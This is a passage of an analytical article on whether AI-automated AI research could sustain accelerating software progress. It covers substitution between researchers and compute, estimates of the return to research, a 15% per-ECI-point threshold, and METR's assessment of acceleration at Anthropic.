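The initial speed-up can matter as much as the sign of λ − β. Suppose software efficiency has been tripling every year and full automation at first makes progress five times as fast. The 20 doublings then take about 11 months if λ − β is 0.2 and almost 13 years if it is −0.2. But even in the slowing case, S grows about 49-fold in the first year, which would have taken three and a half years at the old pace. Progress can therefore be fast even if the loop is not self-sustaining.

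### When computing power is scarce

This derivation assumes that research output always grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, and the supply of it does not grow if the stock of computers is fixed. How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between researchers and computing power, written σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is zero, each experiment needs researchers and computing power in fixed proportions, so an extra researcher with no computer time adds nothing. The higher σ is, the more easily researchers can replace experiments with thinking.

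A standard formula combines researchers L and experimental computing power E with equal weights:

research effort = (½L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½E^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If L and E both start at 1 and only L grows, research effort rises by the factors in the table. For σ = 0 and σ = 1, the formula has to be taken as a limit.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
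| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. In this example, the ceiling is twice the starting level when σ is 0.5. As effort approaches the ceiling, more AI researchers add almost nothing and the feedback stops.

To include this in the acceleration condition, multiply λ by the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more researchers. That percentage starts at 0.5 in all but the first row. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the loop accelerates only when the percentage is above 0.8. If σ is 2, it passes 0.8 once the number of AI researchers has grown more than 16-fold, so a loop that is slowing today could accelerate later. If σ is 1, the percentage stays at 0.5 and the loop never accelerates. If σ is 0.5, the percentage falls towards zero as the number of researchers grows.

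Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to changes in the price of computing power relative to wages. Using their baseline model, they found that labour and computing power are strong substitutes. Using an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI models, they estimated that σ is near zero, which means the two are strong complements.

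A made-up example shows how the same data can support both results. Suppose the relative price of computing power halves and companies respond by using four times as much per researcher. That gives a σ of 2. But if a useful experiment also needs four times as much computing power as before, each researcher runs the same number of experiments even though the price of an experiment has doubled, so σ is zero. The two calculations differ in whether they treat computing power or experiments at the largest scale as the scarce input. Whitfill and Wu also warn that their measures of research computing power and wages rest on limited data.

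Computing power for training can be a bottleneck too. Cunningham and colleagues describe evidence from Hans Gundlach and colleagues that improved algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme version, capability equals T × min(S, T), where T is the computing power for training. If T is 100, raising S from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, but raising it further does nothing until T grows. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may have developed algorithms that favor large runs because they were scaling up anyway. If so, the past is weaker evidence of what researchers could find if computing power stopped growing.

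Humans may also still have to do some research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this case, leaving aside bottlenecks from training and experimental computing power. As software improves, AI becomes cheaper to run, and the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinks. If no task can replace another and humans must still do a tenth of the work, even free and instant AI can make research at most ten times as fast. Further acceleration then depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tenth.

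AI may also improve only part of the software. If training consists of two processes that cost the same and AI makes only one of them cheaper, the total cost can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which could look like self-sustaining acceleration while it lasted. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to verify, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

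The software loop could fail on its own and still be part of a larger economic loop. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues include such loops in an extended model but leave them out of their calculation, partly because they expect them to be slower.

### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which they call the return to research. Acceleration in the simplest model requires a return above 1. If progress is steady, the growth rate of S isn't changing, so λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal β times the growth rate of S. This gives

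λ/β = (growth rate of S) / (growth rate of research effort)

A field in which efficiency doubles whenever research effort doubles has a return of 1. The return, λ/β, shows the direction of change but not its speed. If λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the return is 1.25 and all the doublings together take 7.7 times as long as the first. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the return is the same, but the doublings take about twice as long in total.

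In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated returns for five kinds of software. Their best data were for computer chess, where they used the program Stockfish. For the other four, the table gives ranges that, according to their models, have a 90% probability of containing the true value.

| Software | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.825 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
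| Reinforcement learning (efficiency with data) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles of a standard form | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The chess estimate is below 1, the range for logic solvers is entirely above 1, and the other three ranges include values above and below 1. None of these programs is a large language model. Erdil and colleagues warn that dividing one growth rate by the other overestimates the return, probably by a lot for chess. This happens whenever progress is slowing, because S is then growing faster than the current growth in effort can sustain.

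*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, March 2025) concluded from empirical evidence that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. Davidson and Houlden call their later model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they put little faith in its specific numbers. Their caution is reasonable because the plausible range for the return includes 1, the value at which the answer reverses.

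### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues avoid assuming that research effort is proportional to S. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI models into one score, and follow the loop in three steps.

1. *From software to capability.* The relation between training computing power and ECI scores suggests that doubling S adds about 4.5 points.
2. *From capability to research effort.* Each extra point raises research effort by some percentage, which nobody has measured well.
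3. *From research effort to software.* They take the return to research to be about 1, because software efficiency and research effort each seem to have roughly tripled every year.

The loop sustains itself if 4.5 extra points at least double research effort. That takes about 15% per point, on a logarithmic scale.

To see whether AI has reached this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration by themselves, but seem to be getting stronger.

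They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, but the threshold is just as uncertain, so the true value may not be below it. Their tables cite a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to 7%.

The 9% may also be too high, because the survey measured how much faster people worked, and people are only one input to research. One estimate in the paper is that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If a fourfold gain in staff productivity is given a weight of one third, research effort rises by a factor of about 1.6 (4^(1/3)), or 3% per point.

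| Assumptions | Threshold per ECI point | Observed per ECI point | Self-sustaining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 15% | 9% | no |
| Software improves tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | yes |
| Staff count for a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | no |
| Both changes | 7% | 3% | no |

A single plausible change can therefore reverse the conclusion. The growth of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of any company's research spending goes to running AI. If running AI accounted for 5% of research spending and that input grew 100-fold in a year, research effort would grow by a factor of 3.6 instead of 3, and the threshold would rise to about 18%.

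The 9% is also an average over more than a year, while the condition concerns only the next point. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to add more than the last, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So the average could stay below the threshold for some time after the newest models have crossed it.

### What the laboratories report

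In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much AI does in the company's own research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

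The index has risen strikingly, but it measures who does the work, not how much faster the work goes. If the tasks can't replace one another and AI took over 26% of the human work completely, people could spend all their time on the other 74%, and research would go at most 35% faster. The speedup could be larger if AI also helped with the rest, or smaller if supervision took a lot of time. Anthropic built the index from its own internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

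Counts of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wrote a post examining what such a figure implies about research. In a discussion of the post, a commenter considers a case where coding took half of the staff's time and research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding then took no time, the staff could at most double their other work, so they would need at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that extra code can partly replace other work or that much of it is less valuable than before. Another commenter describes the second possibility, in which a team tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

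Staff surveys are no more reliable. In May 2026 METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and noted that people have trouble answering such surveys accurately.

### An outside look at Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's test scores, computing power and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

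METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The result depends on how the team analysed the scores. Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team treated the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The result also depends on unreleased models that outsiders cannot test. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but that this reading is untenable once the unreleased models are included.

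Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, describes sceptics' objections that the redactions leave the public report short on rigour and that Anthropic's spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than its capabilities.

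METR answered a slightly different objection from the second one. Companies need computing power for training, but also for experiments and for running AI researchers. In the model, growth in either of those last two inputs can speed up progress even when the computing power for training follows its old trend.

Anthropic's own threshold is the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in August that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Hyperdimensional notes that shortly before the two METR reports came out, Anthropic told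 potential investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition.

Much of this disagreement is about how to count. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone raises the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is below two. The same calculation at the top of the confidence interval gives 2.4. Requiring the speed-up to last for some time would move the date again.

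A doubled pace also does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. If the return to research is constant and progress is steady, doubling the growth rate of research effort doubles the growth rate of S, whether the return is 0.8 or 1.2. Anthropic's computing power and use of AI were growing throughout the period. To satisfy the condition, progress would have to keep speeding up after outside inputs stopped growing.

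The survey figures from late 2026 narrow the question somewhat. According to The Indian Express, employees using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If those answers were accurate and staff productivity were the same as research effort, that doubling would meet the 15% threshold if the new model scored less than about 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5. If staff account for a third of research effort, the new model would have to be within 1.5 points. But the answers came from informal polls and interviews, and a twelvefold gain for individuals is hard to reconcile with a twofold gain in the pace of progress unless the answers are inflated, other inputs are scarce or the returns to effort diminish steeply.

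### Why the numbers are hard to pin down

The evidence for acceleration comes from a fairly small number of models, and the condition concerns a change in the growth rate, which is harder to measure than the growth rate itself. Suppose AI does all the research, outside inputs are constant and a company's best model gains 10 ECI points in six months. With 6.5 points for each unit of ln S, the model predicts these gains for the next six months:

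| λ − β | Gain in the next six months |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14.5 points |
| 0.05 | 10.8 points |
| −0.05 | 9.3 points |
| −0.2 | 7.6 points |

If each score has a standard error of one point, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 2.4 points. A year of data could then distinguish λ − β = 0.2 from λ − β = −0.2 fairly well, but could not distinguish 0.05 from −0.05. Over many doublings, though, the loop would run away at 0.05 and fade at −0.05.

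It is also hard to separate the effects of inputs that grow together. Cunningham and colleagues collected figures suggesting that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. If both inputs and research effort triple every year, the data fit the formula effort = staff^0.9 × computing power^0.1 just as well as the same formula with the exponents swapped. But if AI later multiplies the number of researchers by 100 with no extra computing power, the first formula predicts 63 times as much research effort and the second predicts 1.6 times as much.

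Definitions also change during measurement. Software efficiency can refer to the compute needed to reach a given score in pre-training or to produce a finished product after every stage of training. Partly for that reason, estimates of its growth range from threefold to tenfold a year. The tests in the index change as models reach the top of the old ones. Most of the tests have clear right answers, and progress on such tasks may overstate progress on the open-ended parts of research. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to such narrow skills is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

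The people who produce the estimates also overlap. Cunningham and Whitfill both work at METR, Whitfill and Wu contributed to the 2026 model, and Ho's work supplies both chess estimates and figures for the growth of software efficiency. This is normal in a small field, but agreement between the papers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

### What would separate the two sides

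The clearest test would hold staff and computing power constant, let AI do the research, and time several successive doublings of software efficiency. Each doubling should take less time than the last if λ − β is above zero, and more if it is below zero. No leading company is likely to freeze its computing power for a test, but a chip shortage or an agreed slowdown could create similar conditions. Continued acceleration with no growth in computing power would be strong evidence for a self-sustaining loop. If progress slowed instead, the cause could be diminishing returns or a shortage of experiments, which have different implications for progress once computing power grows again.

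Smaller experiments could measure the steps of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model raises productivity. A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare their progress on real training problems. If a model that scores two ECI points higher raised research effort by well over 30%, the second step would exceed the 15% threshold.

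They propose measuring substitution by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental computing power, perhaps with AI researchers in place of human ones to save money. They also suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But small changes reveal little about σ. In the formula above, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, a difference managers could hardly detect by guessing. With 100 times the researchers, research effort rises by a factor of 2 if σ is 0.5 and by a factor of 30 if it is 2. Experiments therefore need to give some teams far more AI labour while keeping their computing power constant.

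Companies already record much of the rest and would only need to publish it. Cunningham and colleagues ask for each company's growth in software efficiency, its split of research spending between staff, experiments, data and running AI, and the share of its technical advances that AI produced. With those figures, outsiders could recalculate the threshold every few months. The dispute would then be more about whether the measured return stays above or below the threshold, and less about the size of a single speed-up.
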